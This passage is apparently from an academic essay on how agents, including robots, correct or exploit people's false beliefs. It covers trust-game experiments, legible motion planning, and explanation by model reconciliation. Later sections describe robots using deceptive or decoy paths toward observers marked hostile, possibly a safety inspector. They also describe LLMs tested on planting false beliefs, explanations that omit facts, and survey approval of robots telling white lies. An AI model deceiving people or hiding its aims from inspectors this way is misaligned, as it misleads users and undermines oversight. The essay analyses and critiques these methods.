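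A rule of meeting people's expectations therefore does not stop an agent from managing those expectations. Adding a penalty for misleading people about what to expect could strengthen the rule, but this would be a separate commitment to honesty, which does not follow from wanting to avoid disappointing people.

### Which expectations people meet

Evidence that expectations influence generosity comes mostly from two laboratory games. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other takes what they are given. In a trust game, one player can give money to another, who then decides how much to return. Heintz and colleagues review experiments of both kinds.

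Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) let some players send messages in a game of this second type. Players who made promises were much more likely to act generously than players in a version without messages, and they also believed their partners expected more. Among players with similar beliefs about their partners' expectations, those with and without messages acted generously at the same rate. This suggests that promises work by raising expectations.

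Vanberg (2008) tested that explanation by switching partners. After the messages, each player had a 50% chance of being paired with someone new, who had received a promise from another player and did not know about the switch. Players believed that the new partners expected just as much as the original ones, but were much less likely to be generous to them than to partners they had made a promise to. Vanberg concluded that a wish to avoid disappointing others does not explain why people keep promises. Heintz and colleagues interpret the result more narrowly, as evidence that people feel little pressure to meet an expectation that somebody else created.

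Ellingsen and colleagues (2010) asked recipients to guess how much they would receive and showed each guess to the person deciding how much to give. In their dictator game, guesses and gifts had almost no correlation (−0.075, p = 0.497). Heintz and colleagues object that the recipients guessed what dictators gave on average, so the guesses expressed neither a hope nor a view about a particular person. They borrow a distinction between forecasts people hope will come true and forecasts they fear will. For example, someone who expects her dancing partner to step on her feet does not give him a motive to do it.

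In their own experiment, Heintz and colleagues gave student dictators €10 each. In one condition, 47 dictators stated how much they would send if their partner expected €0, €1, and so on up to €10. In a control condition, 45 others stated how much they would send for each possible last digit of their partner's ID card. The control tested whether people vary their answers just because an experimenter asks the same question many times.

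When the partner expected nothing, 51% of dictators sent nothing. When the partner expected half, 29% sent nothing and 38% sent exactly half. Gifts rose modestly as expectations rose from €0 to €5, with a correlation of 0.2 (p = 0.0007). Above €5, gifts and expectations were not significantly related. Over the whole range, about 32% of dictators gave significantly more as expectations rose, compared with 7% in the control condition. About 15% gave significantly less, and 30% gave nearly the same amount every time.

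The evidence that some people respond to expectations is fairly good, because each dictator answered for every level of expectation. The size of the effect elsewhere is less clear, because the question explicitly stated what the dictator's partner expected, and the control sessions took place about six months later with different students. The results also count against the simple model in which a guilt-averse person gives more the more their partner expects, without limit. Heintz and colleagues suggest that people ignore expectations they consider unjustified, and that giving may stop rising at half the money because most people consider that a fair share.

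The false expectations that people are readiest to fulfil are often those that cost them least. Someone who wrongly expects €9 will probably receive much less and discover the mistake, while someone who wrongly expects nothing has about an even chance of receiving nothing and staying wrong.

### Managing what others expect

Other experiments in the review let people avoid an expectation instead of meeting it. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) asked dictators to divide $10, then offered them $9 to leave without the recipient learning that there had been a game. Of these dictators, 28% took the offer, including some who had planned to share equally. Someone who cared only about money would have kept all $10, and someone who cared about the recipient's share would not have chosen to leave the recipient with nothing. The guilt-averse Ines would take the offer, because she prefers keeping $9 without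 guilt to splitting the $10 equally.

Winking and Mizer (2013) removed the expectation. At a bus stop in Las Vegas, an actor gave casino chips to a stranger and suggested sharing them with another person waiting there, who was on the phone and appeared not to notice. None of the 30 strangers shared anything. Heintz and colleagues think this was mainly because the other person expected nothing, while Winking and Mizer attribute laboratory generosity to the presence of an experimenter. The result fits both explanations, because the strangers also did not know they were in an experiment. Koch and Normann (2008) better isolated the effect of the recipient's expectation. They kept the laboratory setting but told dictators that recipients did not know about the game, and the number of gifts fell by half.

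Ockenfels and Werner (2012) came closest to studying someone who exploits a mistake. Recipients in their experiment knew that the dictator had received one of two amounts, but not which. Many dictators who had received the larger amount sent a fair share of the smaller one. A recipient who gets half of the smaller amount will reasonably become more confident that the dictator had only that amount. By meeting a reasonable expectation, these dictators made the recipient more likely to reach a false conclusion.

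People also try to change expectations by talking. Andreoni and Rao (2011) found that dictators gave much more than usual when recipients could send them a message, and much less when the dictators could explain their decisions. Heintz and colleagues interpret this as each side arguing for the expectation that suited it. Recipients usually appealed to equality, while dictators defended unequal shares. We would expect this pattern from the example of Ines and Jack, but it doesn't establish that recipients deliberately exploited anyone's guilt, because a request can also work by reminding someone of a norm they already accept.

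### When trust makes itself true

Meeting a false expectation sometimes makes it true in a way that benefits both people. Trust-responsiveness is the tendency to become more trustworthy on seeing that someone trusts you. Suppose Jack has 5 and can keep it or hand it to Ines. If he hands it over, it triples to 15, and she decides how much to return. Ines would return nothing if she thought Jack expected nothing. But Jack probably wouldn't give up 5 unless he expected at least 5 back, so she can infer something about his expectation from his decision to trust her. If she thinks he expects 7, she returns 7 to avoid letting him down.

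Jack's belief that Ines would return 7 was false until she learned of it, and it became true because she did. However, he may still think that she would have returned the money whatever he expected. Jack could also use this effect deliberately by acting more trusting than he feels, giving Ines a false second-order belief to make his hopes come true.

Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2009) found evidence of this effect in a trust game in which second players learned what their partners expected. Those who faced low expectations returned significantly less than those who faced high ones, so distrust can also be self-fulfilling.

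In the stag hunt, a game about cooperation that Nguyen and colleagues use, low expectations can be hard to escape. In one version, two hunters get 40 each if they hunt a stag together and 20 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. Suppose Ines thinks Jack will hunt hares. If she also believes he expects to get 25, hunting hares would leave him 5 short, so she will hunt the stag if her guilt sensitivity is above 4. If she believes he expects 20 or less, hunting hares won't disappoint him, so she will hunt hares however high her guilt sensitivity is.

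Some people might react to low expectations by defying them. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, describe players who would normally act selfishly but cooperate when the other player is certain they will not. These players correct a false low opinion by acting against it. But the correction works only while the other player remains pessimistic, because they become selfish again once the other player expects better.

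Making a belief true doesn't always benefit the person who holds it. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which one player submits a proposal that goes at random to one of two reviewers. The first reviewer prefers to accept if she thinks the proposer is confident enough, while the second always rejects. The proposer enjoys success more when he expected it, but also suffers much more from rejection. If everyone expects the first reviewer to accept, she does, and the proposal succeeds half the time. The proposer's average payoff is then −1, because rejection by the second reviewer hurts him more than acceptance by the first benefits him. If everyone expects the first reviewer to reject, she does, and his payoff is 0.

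### When nothing contradicts the mistake

The standard way to solve games of this kind assumes that players have no false beliefs. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that a psychological Nash equilibrium requires each player to choose the best strategy given their beliefs, and everyone's beliefs to match the strategies that the players actually follow. Bjorndahl and colleagues point out that a game in which one player wants to surprise another may therefore have no equilibrium, since nobody can surprise a person whose beliefs are accurate.

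Self-confirming equilibrium is a weaker idea that allows lasting mistakes. Each player still does what is best given their beliefs, but those beliefs only have to be right about what the player observes and can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

Suppose Jack believes that Ines would return nothing, so he keeps his 5 every time. If he handed it over, she would infer that he expected 7 back, and would return 7. Jack therefore misses out on 2 each round, and he never finds out because he would see what she does only if he trusted her. Ines may know that he is wrong about her, but she can't prove it within the game because she acts only after he hands over the money.

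The supervisor of the explicable robot can get stuck in the same way. Every day she predicts that the robot will take the southern corridor, and every day it does. If the robot's penalty for looking strange is greater than 2, it has no reason to change its route. Her map is wrong about the northern corridor, and she will not discover the mistake by watching a robot that always goes south.

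## Showing the truth on purpose

If the robot went north once, the supervisor would see that the corridor is open. An agent can choose an action partly because it will inform someone, even if another action would suit its task slightly better.

Showing the truth on purpose makes most sense when ordinary behaviour would correct the mistake late or never. The onlooker at the junction finds out where the car is going only when it turns, and may have stepped into the road by then. If the driver moves towards the centre line a few seconds early, the onlooker can wait on the kerb. An uncorrected mistake can also grow, as it did in the two-goal experiment at high predictability weights. And a supervisor who learns early that the corridor is open can send everyone else the short way too.

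### Legibility and predictability

Roboticists call a robot's movement legible if an observer who doesn't know its goal can infer it early and confidently from the part of the path seen so far. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes this from predictable movement, which follows the path that an observer who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient one. The paper's experiments supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict.

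Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, describe a planner that maximises a legibility score. Write S for the robot's starting position, Q for its present position, and V_G(q) for the lowest cost of getting from q to goal G. The observer's belief in each goal is:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

The symbol ∝ means that the values for all the goals are scaled to add up to 1. The observer favours goals that have become cheaper to reach since the robot set off. (The full formula also includes the cost of the path so far, but this is the same for every goal and cancels out.) The score is then:

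Legibility = ∫ P(G_R | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G_R is the robot's real goal, and f(t) is a weight such as T − t, where T is the length of the movement. The score is the observer's average belief in the real goal, weighted toward early moments. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 at three successive moments, beliefs of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give a score of 0.5, while beliefs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.77.

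A robot that maximises this score exaggerates. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up the right-hand one of two objects. The straight path is the predictable one, but for the first few centimetres it could lead to either object. A path that bulges to the right makes the left-hand object harder to reach and so a less likely goal. If the effort of reaching a goal is half the squared distance to it, only movement in the direction from the wrong goal to the correct one changes the odds. Exaggeration is also a principle of Disney animation, according to Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, and here it follows from the formula.

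With this cost, the formula gives the same likelihood ratio, exp(−2y), as the one-step version of the two-goal example. In that example, a robot that ignored the observer moved to y = −1, which raised the observer's belief in the right goal from 0.30 to 0.76. Overshooting to y = −1.5 raises it to 0.90, at a task cost of 0.125. The planner that penalised surprise would never go past y = −1, because both the task cost and the surprise increase beyond that point.

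How much a robot needs to exaggerate its path depends on the scene. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the path needs to bulge more when the goals are close together. If the real goal is the middle one of three, the straight path is the most legible, because bending either way would suggest a neighbouring goal.

### How people read exaggerated movement

Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that, with two goals, their planner can keep raising its score by bending the path further outwards. The observer in the formula only compares the two goals and doesn't consider whether the robot has broken down. They therefore capped the path's cost at β, because a path with a higher cost is more unexpected.

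To test the limit, β, the researchers recruited 320 people online and kept 297 usable responses. Each person watched a slow 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it once they felt confident which goal it was heading for. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The researchers compared the fully predictable path with six increasingly exaggerated ones, with β doubling from 10 to 320. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and the average score was highest at 40.

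The researchers had expected the score to fall again at high limits, but it did not fall significantly. At the highest limits, people tended either to guess at the start or to wait until the end. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path, named a goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Success and confidence were higher at a limit of 40 than at either extreme. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between limits of 40 and 320, which is probably a misprint, since the test statistic beside it implies about 0.02 before any correction for multiple comparisons.) People who saw the most exaggerated path believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal.

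This is good evidence that moderate exaggeration helps people recognise a goal sooner, at least on a screen. But the participants had no reason to favour either goal at the start, so the experiments show how legible motion helps people who are undecided. Someone already confident in the wrong goal may need more evidence, or may be quicker to decide that the robot is malfunctioning.

Results in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) suggest that when people worked with a physical robot, predictable and legible motion improved performance, made the work more fluent, and increased trust and comfort. Other researchers have found that exaggeration isn't always necessary, because simple, straight movements can express intent just as well, depending on how human-like the robot is.

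Making an agent more legible can also make it worse at its task. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, trained a simulated agent to get through tunnels while staying on cells of its own colour, and then rewarded it for showing which colour it was following. As they increased the reward, their measure of legibility rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but the agent's chance of finishing a tunnel without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. A small reward raised legibility to 0.36 and lowered the success rate to 95%.

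### Rewarding an agent for what the observer believes

Legible motion is one case of a more general method. A Markov decision process is a standard model of a series of choices, in which each action changes the situation with known probabilities and earns a reward. The reward normally depends only on the situation and the action. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) introduced observer-aware Markov decision processes, in which the reward also depends on what an observer believes about the agent's "type", such as its goal or abilities. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) explain and extend the model in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*.

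The agent assumes that the observer updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each type of agent, the observer works out the long-run value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, and expects an agent of that type to choose a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The temperature τ measures how erratic the observer thinks the agent is. Suppose there are two actions, one better by 1 for an agent going right and the other better by 1 for an agent going left. Seeing the first action multiplies the odds on "right" by 2.7 at τ = 1 but by only 1.3 at τ = 4, because an observer who expects frequent mistakes learns little from any one action.

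To produce legible behaviour, the designer penalises the agent at every step by the distance between the observer's belief and certainty of the truth. For the onlooker who is 70% sure of "left" when the truth is "right", that distance is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or 0.99. It falls to 0.52 once the move towards the centre line has raised belief in "right" to 63%. Because the penalty recurs, the agent does better by correcting the mistake early. The same model can produce other kinds of behaviour if the designer changes the reward. For explicable behaviour, the penalty is the probability the observer assigns to the agent acting at random. For predictable behaviour, it is the chance that the observer's best guess about the next step is wrong.

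In Miura and Zilberstein's version, the observer sees everything the agent does. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa had criticised the same assumption in earlier algorithms for legible motion, because real observers watch from a particular viewpoint. Lepers and colleagues give the observer only partial observations, from which it must infer both what has happened and what the agent is doing. The agent knows the whole situation and what the observer has seen.

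An agent may then have a reason to go where the observer can see it. If the supervisor's only camera is at the storeroom door, the robot looks the same on arrival whichever corridor it took, so taking the northern one no longer corrects her belief unless she learns about it in some other way, such as from the arrival time. If a second camera covers one end of the northern corridor, the robot can correct her by going past it. The extended model also allows the agent's goal to change along the way, so a belief that was true at the start can become false.

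In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) argue that legible planning requires second-order beliefs. A robot that is wrong about how the observer interprets its movements may exaggerate them in a direction that means nothing to the observer.

### Teaching by demonstration

*Taking others for granted*, by Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg, cites work on teaching by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021) as evidence that people act strategically when they know others will infer their goals from what they do. Someone who is just doing a task picks the action that is best for the task, while someone demonstrating it also considers what a learner will conclude.

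Suppose a warehouse worker puts red parcels in the left bin and blue ones in the right. A newcomer is 70% sure that the worker is sorting by size, with large parcels going left, and 30% sure that she is sorting by colour. The nearest parcel is large and red. It goes left under either rule, so the newcomer would learn nothing from watching her sort it. To teach the newcomer, the worker can skip it and put a small red parcel in the left bin instead. If the newcomer assumes the worker makes mistakes 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of the colour rule is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the newcomer's belief in that rule rises from 30% to 89%.

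A learner who knows that this is a demonstration can learn more from it by asking why she passed the nearest parcel. But if they think she is just working, the same detour might mislead them into concluding that small parcels are urgent.

### What people want others to believe

The teacher wants the newcomer to believe something true about parcels. People also care about what others believe about them, and Btesh and colleagues call aims of this kind presentational goals. They model a person whose choice of action a maximises, apart from some randomness:

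U(a) = α R_B(a) + β R_G(a) + δ Pres(a)

R_B is the person's own reward, and R_G is the reward to someone else watching. The weights α and β measure how much the person cares about each, and β here is unrelated to the limit on exaggeration. Pres(a) is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the watcher will believe about β after seeing the action and what the person wants the watcher to believe. The weight δ measures how much the person cares about Pres(a).

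The model predicts that people will do less to show good intentions if the watcher already thinks well of them, if the watcher's mind is hard to change, or if nobody is watching. To test this, the researchers recruited 99 people for an online game. A character asked each player to deliver an item on the way to a work meeting. Players who took the longest road delivered the item in full view but arrived very late. Those who took the shortest road openly left it undelivered. On a middle road, players could choose whether to deliver the item, and the character would not know whether they had.

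The probability of delivery was 77% when the character distrusted the player and 79% when trust was moderate, but only 50% when the character already trusted the player. The probability was 79% for characters whose beliefs changed easily, 69% for those with firmer beliefs and 63% for those who never changed their minds. Players were much more punctual when the character was absent. The full model explained 62% of the variation in choices, compared with 25% for the model without presentational goals. The full model explained 76% of the variation for one half of the players but only 22% for the other half.

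If people behave like this elsewhere, they will work to correct a false bad opinion of themselves but not a false good one. However, the experiment may overstate how readily people take advantage of trust. The players received a flat fee, so being late did not reduce their pay. They had also practised with each version of the character for five days of game time and watched its reactions. Under the published formula for those reactions, openly failing to deliver did not change the character's trust. Players could therefore have learned that ignoring a trusting character had no consequences. Btesh and colleagues acknowledge that players may have learned which path to take with each character without reasoning about its beliefs.

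### The same method with a false target

The main objection to choosing actions for their effect on beliefs is that the method can also create false beliefs. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest applying their method to deceptive motion. In the one-step example, if the robot uses 0.125 to stop short, at y = −0.5, instead of overshooting, belief in its real goal reaches only 0.54.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) use a single setting to control how clearly a robot's movement shows its intent. The setting runs from −1 for the most ambiguous movement, through 0 for the predictable path, to 1 for the most legible. A designer could switch the robot from informing people to confusing them by changing this number, though the researchers tested it only in simulation, without human observers.

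A robot can show its goal to some observers while hiding it from others. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, consider robots that move among friendly and hostile observers, each of whom sees only part of the area. They define illegibility by replacing the observer's belief in the real goal with 1 minus that belief, so a path's legibility and illegibility add up to 1. The designer gives each observer a "motive" between −1 and 1, and the robot looks for a path that is legible to observers with positive motives and illegible to those with negative ones.

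The robot can deal with hostile observers by staying out of their sight, keeping several goals equally plausible, or heading for a decoy. To head for a decoy, the planner replaces the real goal in the legibility formula with a false one. Sometimes the robot does better by staying in a hostile observer's view to mislead them.

The method needs observers to have different views. If a friend and an enemy with equal weights see the same part of the path and start with the same beliefs, every path scores 1 and the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. The method also relies on the designer to decide who counts as hostile, so a company could give a negative motive to a safety inspector as easily as to a burglar.

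The misuse of a method does not make its honest use wrong. People use the same words and grammar to lie and to tell the truth, and we don't condemn speech for that. The moral difference depends on which belief the designer makes the robot try to produce, and a designer can commit to producing only true ones. I think this answers the claim that informative action is wrong in itself. It is less reassuring to an observer who sees only the robot's movement and can't tell which belief it is trying to produce.

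Misleading people is also harder than informing them in some settings. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, could give characters particular beliefs without conversation. The models had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that each character saw the right events. Some goals required a true belief and others a false one, and some concerned what one character believed about another's beliefs. Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people divided the same tasks among themselves, with one attempt per task.

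GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its results varied more with the setting of the story. All six models and the humans did better when the goal was a true belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high on false-belief tasks as on true-belief tasks. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of true-belief tasks would pass about 60% of false-belief ones.

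Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for efforts to make AI systems behave as people intend. They explain that creating a false belief requires controlling what a character doesn't see, while a true belief needs nothing hidden. A robot that uses a decoy faces a similar difficulty, because it must eventually turn towards its real goal. But the result measures how well the models mislead when someone asks them to, and is little evidence of whether they would choose to. The gap may also shrink as models improve.

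### Whether exaggeration is itself misleading

Even a robot that aims only to give an observer true beliefs takes a path it would not take if nobody were watching. In the one-step example, the observer assumes the robot is simply heading for its goal, and the robot exploits this assumption by overshooting, which raises the observer's confidence from 0.76 to 0.90. Someone could object that the robot is overstating its case.

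However, the exaggeration still works if the observer knows about it. Suppose the observer expects the robot to overshoot whichever goal it is heading for, and so predicts a position of +1.5 for one goal and −1.5 for the other. The likelihood ratio for the right goal becomes exp(−3y), which is about 90 at y = −1.5, and the observer's belief in that goal rises to 0.97. Knowing the robot's policy makes the observer more confident of the truth. By contrast, a decoy tends to stop working once people understand it, as Gray and Breazeal found when they showed participants both of the robot's hands.

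An exaggerated path can still create false beliefs about other things. In Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up, people who watched the most exaggerated path were more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal, which was false. When there are obstacles, the planner may also make the robot's goal clear by sending it closer to one than people expect, and an onlooker could conclude that the robot hasn't noticed the obstacle. A driver who moves out early to show that the car will turn right may convince someone behind that there is a pothole on the left. The driver could use the indicator to signal the turn without suggesting anything about the road.

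## Telling the observer what is wrong

An onlooker who sees the driver switch the indicator from left to right knows the driver is telling them something. Someone who watches a robot overshoot may change their mind about its goal without realising that it moved that way for their benefit, and so have no reason to question the movement. A supervisor who hears the robot say "the northern corridor is clear" can ask how it knows, ask about the lift, or refuse to believe it.

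People can guard only against influence they notice. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests, for example, that social media users would be much warier of the platforms if they realised the platforms were profiling them.

A statement changes a belief through the likelihood ratio, as other evidence does, so its effect depends on how reliable the listener thinks the speaker is. Suppose the supervisor is 80% sure that the northern corridor is blocked. If she thinks the robot would say "clear" 95% of the time when the corridor is clear and 5% of the time when it is blocked, hearing "clear" raises her belief that the corridor is clear from 20% to 83%. If she put the second figure at 50%, her belief would rise only to 32%. Her doubt makes it harder for a truthful robot to correct her, but it also limits the damage that a lying or mistaken robot can do.

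### Reconciling two models

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, worked out what a robot should say when its plan makes no sense to a human observer. An explicable robot would change its plan to fit the observer's model. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and corrects the model:

1. The robot finds the best plan in its own model.
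2. It checks that plan against the human's model. If the plan seems to fail there, or another plan looks cheaper, it needs explaining.
3. It lists every difference between the two models, including differences about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, does and costs.
4. It tries correcting one difference, then two, and so on, until its plan is the best one in the corrected model.

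The result is a "minimally complete explanation", the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan look optimal. The researchers' example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block to another place, and its plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The human does not know three things:

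- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot can also lower its torso with a separate crouching action. If every action is weighted equally, the eight possible sets of corrections give the following results.

| Corrections | Shortest plan in the corrected model | Does the robot's plan look best? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps, without tucking | No, tucking looks pointless |
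| A | 4 steps, with tucking | Yes |
| B | 4 steps, with crouching | No, it seems to fail |
| C | 3 steps, without tucking | No, tucking looks pointless |
| A and B | 5 steps, with both | No, it seems to fail |
| A and C | 4 steps, with tucking | Yes |
| B and C | 4 steps, with either | Yes, tied with crouching |
| A, B and C | 4 steps, with tucking | Yes |

The robot therefore says only that it has to tuck its arm before moving.

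With ten differences, there are 1,024 sets to consider. In tests on four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, finding the smallest explanation took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. In another set of block-stacking problems, the robot had to give only two or three corrections out of ten, but in some delivery problems it had to give all five.

The method assumes that the robot already has the human's model and that the human plans as well as the robot does. It also requires every correction to match the robot's own model, so the corrections are true only as far as the robot knows. If the robot has the outdated map, its explanation will pass its own mistakes on to the human. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a conversation in which the human disputes a correction and perhaps changes the robot's model instead.

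### What a short explanation leaves false

After hearing about the arm, the human still thinks the robot can move with its torso raised. Suppose she later reads in a manual that it has to lower its torso to move. This is true, but the robot's plan now seems to fail, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

To prevent this, the researchers define a "minimally monotonic explanation", the smallest set of corrections that keeps the plan looking optimal whatever else the human learns about the robot's model. In the example, A and C would be enough, as would B and C. The paper gives B and C, so the human still believes that the robot could crouch without tucking its arm.

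A critic could call this lying by omission, because the robot knows of three mistakes and corrects only as many as it must to make its own plan look sensible. The researchers defend such omissions by pointing out that doctors give patients less detail than they give colleagues, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. A robot that leaves something out for brevity is not deceiving anyone, if deceiving means intentionally keeping up a false belief. But the comparison with school is generous to the robot, because students usually know there is more to learn, while the human watching Fetch may think she has heard everything.

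The comparison with doctors also has limits. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor holds back part of the truth. They cite *Chester v Afshar*, a 2004 case in which a court found against a surgeon who had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that she would have refused the operation. They also report that support for withholding information has fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. An omission is easier to defend when none of the listener's decisions depend on the missing fact. Model reconciliation does not check for this, because it tests corrections only against the robot's plan.

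### Which mistakes to correct, and when

In Bolander and Grosinger's *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, an agent chooses what to say by considering what will happen to the listener. In the main example, a robot called Rob is with a woman called Hanna, who has poured herself a coffee and thinks a dispenser on the table contains sugar, when it contains salt. She also thinks the blue car behind her house is red, a mistake that may never matter. Rob should tell her about the salt if she is about to use the dispenser. If she is skipping coffee, the salt does not matter, and mentioning it might be "meddlesome".

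The logic represents Hanna's view as a set of possible situations, called worlds, ranked by how plausible she finds them. She ranks the sugar world above the salt world. She believes whatever is true in the most plausible of the worlds she cannot tell apart. Believing something here means being willing to act on it without hesitation, so if she were unsure about the dispenser, the two worlds would rank equally.

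Bolander and Grosinger separate belief from expectation because Hanna will learn things along the way. To find what she expects of a future moment, they look at the worlds that she cannot tell apart in advance. To find what she will believe at that moment, they look only at those she still cannot tell apart when she gets there. When Rob considers the moment after her first sip, she expects the coffee to be sweet, but she will know that it is salty. (The expectation here is about how her own actions will turn out, rather than about what another agent will do.)

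Rob also needs a description of the outcomes that Hanna would want to avoid, such as disgust. A statement is then a relevant announcement if it meets three conditions:

1. Hanna is not in an undesirable situation now.
2. Her coming actions will lead to one, and she expects that they won't.
3. If Rob makes the statement first and she still takes those actions, she will expect any undesirable outcome that follows.

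"The dispenser contains salt" meets all three. Rob's job is to tell Hanna this, and she can then choose whether to drink her coffee black or look for sugar elsewhere.

Whether a statement is relevant depends on when it is made. If Rob tells Hanna about the salt after she has poured it but before she sips, he still prevents disgust, although she has to make a new coffee. After the sip, there is nothing left to correct. But if Rob speaks as early as possible, he may not know what she will do and may interrupt her for nothing. The researchers think he should let Hanna finish a phone call before mentioning the salt, but that he might be right to interrupt the call if she needs insulin.

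In a longer example, Hanna may go hiking or stay at home with her tablet, and her raincoat has fallen through a hole in her backpack. While both plans are open, a warning about the hole may turn out to be irrelevant. Once she picks up the backpack to leave, Rob knows that she is going hiking, and she can still mend the hole and fetch the coat. On the mountain, the warning is still formally relevant, but she would have to travel home to act on it.

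The second condition covers only harms that people don't expect, so it misses those they accept because of a false belief. The supervisor who thinks the northern corridor is blocked, for example, sends people the long way round and expects them to have a long walk. Even if a long walk counted as undesirable, the robot would have nothing to announce under the definition, because she already expects it.

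The definition also doesn't require the statement to be true. If Hanna could just about imagine that the dispenser contains soap powder, which would taste equally bad, falsely telling her that it does would meet all three conditions. The researchers' method of constructing an announcement avoids the falsehood here. They collect the worlds in which Hanna would escape the bad outcome and announce that she is in none of them, which rules out sugar without asserting that there is soap.

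Bolander and Grosinger prove that this method can decide whether a relevant announcement exists, and find one if it does, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Size here means the size of the model after all the actions, which can be very large. If each of ten actions can turn out in two ways, one starting world can lead to 1,024 outcomes. The result also assumes that someone has given Rob the sequence of actions in advance, and that the undesirable outcome is a fact about the world rather than about what someone believes. Finding the shortest announcement is harder, and the researchers cannot guarantee polynomial time for it.

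Their example also depends on trust. The logic treats an announcement as moving the salt world above the sugar world in Hanna's ranking, which assumes that she believes Rob. She can still change her mind later, since sugar remains possible in her ranking, but the model doesn't cover the case where she hears Rob and doesn't believe him.

### How people give and receive explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation on people in a study that shares its main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, with the 2017 paper. In the first of two experiments, participants played a robot in a damaged building. They saw the true map, a plan, and a teammate's outdated map, which they could annotate to explain the plan, and each participant explained 12 plans. The researchers asked 12 people to show that each plan worked and was the best available, and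 asked another 10 to do so with as little information as possible.

Participants with no limit mostly reported every difference between the maps, while those with the limit mostly gave minimally complete explanations. The maps were small and nobody was short of time, so full disclosure took little effort. Still, the result makes it harder to defend omission as what people naturally do, since these participants mostly left things out only when the researchers told them to be brief. Some also skipped facts the teammate could work out from the robot's success, such as that a corridor is clear if the robot has driven through it.

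In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged the robot's plans. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the plans correctly. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

This is reasonable evidence that people can use such corrections, but a player who simply trusted the robot would often have been right too, because plans that came with complete explanations were optimal. The incomplete explanations, which covered only the actions in the robot's plan, are a better test because on some maps they left open whether a better route existed. Players mostly judged those plans correctly as well. The published results do not cover what players believed about the rest of the building afterwards, and the robot never gave a false explanation.

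### White lies

The search for corrections would work just as well with false ones. If corrections don't have to match the robot's model, the shortest convincing explanation may be a lie. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, points out that a machine could move a person's model towards something other than the machine's own model, as when a personal assistant tells white lies to get its owner to eat healthily.

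Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people recruited online to imagine a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. One member is taking a roundabout route because rubble blocks several places, and the other asks why. An honest explanation would have to list all the blockages. Falsely saying that a particular door is blocked would be enough to explain the route. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, whether it was fine to give the false explanation because it explained the plan more effectively.

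For 49 participants both teammates were human, for 50 a robot was speaking to a human, and for 48 a human was speaking to a robot. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, most clearly when the listener was a robot, with about 60% approving in that case. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, only participants with a robot listener still leaned towards accepting it. Across all the scenarios, which included other ways of misleading a teammate, responses clustered at the two ends of the scale. Responses were almost identical whether a human or a robot was misleading a human.

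The participants also rated a true explanation that the speaker had not used while planning, namely that the two sides of the building were not connected in the upper part of the map. When both teammates were human, more than half approved and only 15% objected. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation. If a robot can find a true summary like this one, it can therefore be honest and as brief as it would be with the lie.

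The researchers conclude that the public is positive, at least in the abstract, about lying for the greater good. The evidence for this is weak, because the question included a reason for approving of the lie, no lives depended on the answer, and nobody took the role of the person being lied to. The change in approval when discovery became likely is more informative, because people who approve of a lie only while it stays secret seem to expect the listener to object. If listeners learn that robots sometimes lie to save time, they will also give less weight to true explanations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati raise a similar worry about placebos, which work only while patients trust their doctors.

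### When speech is not enough

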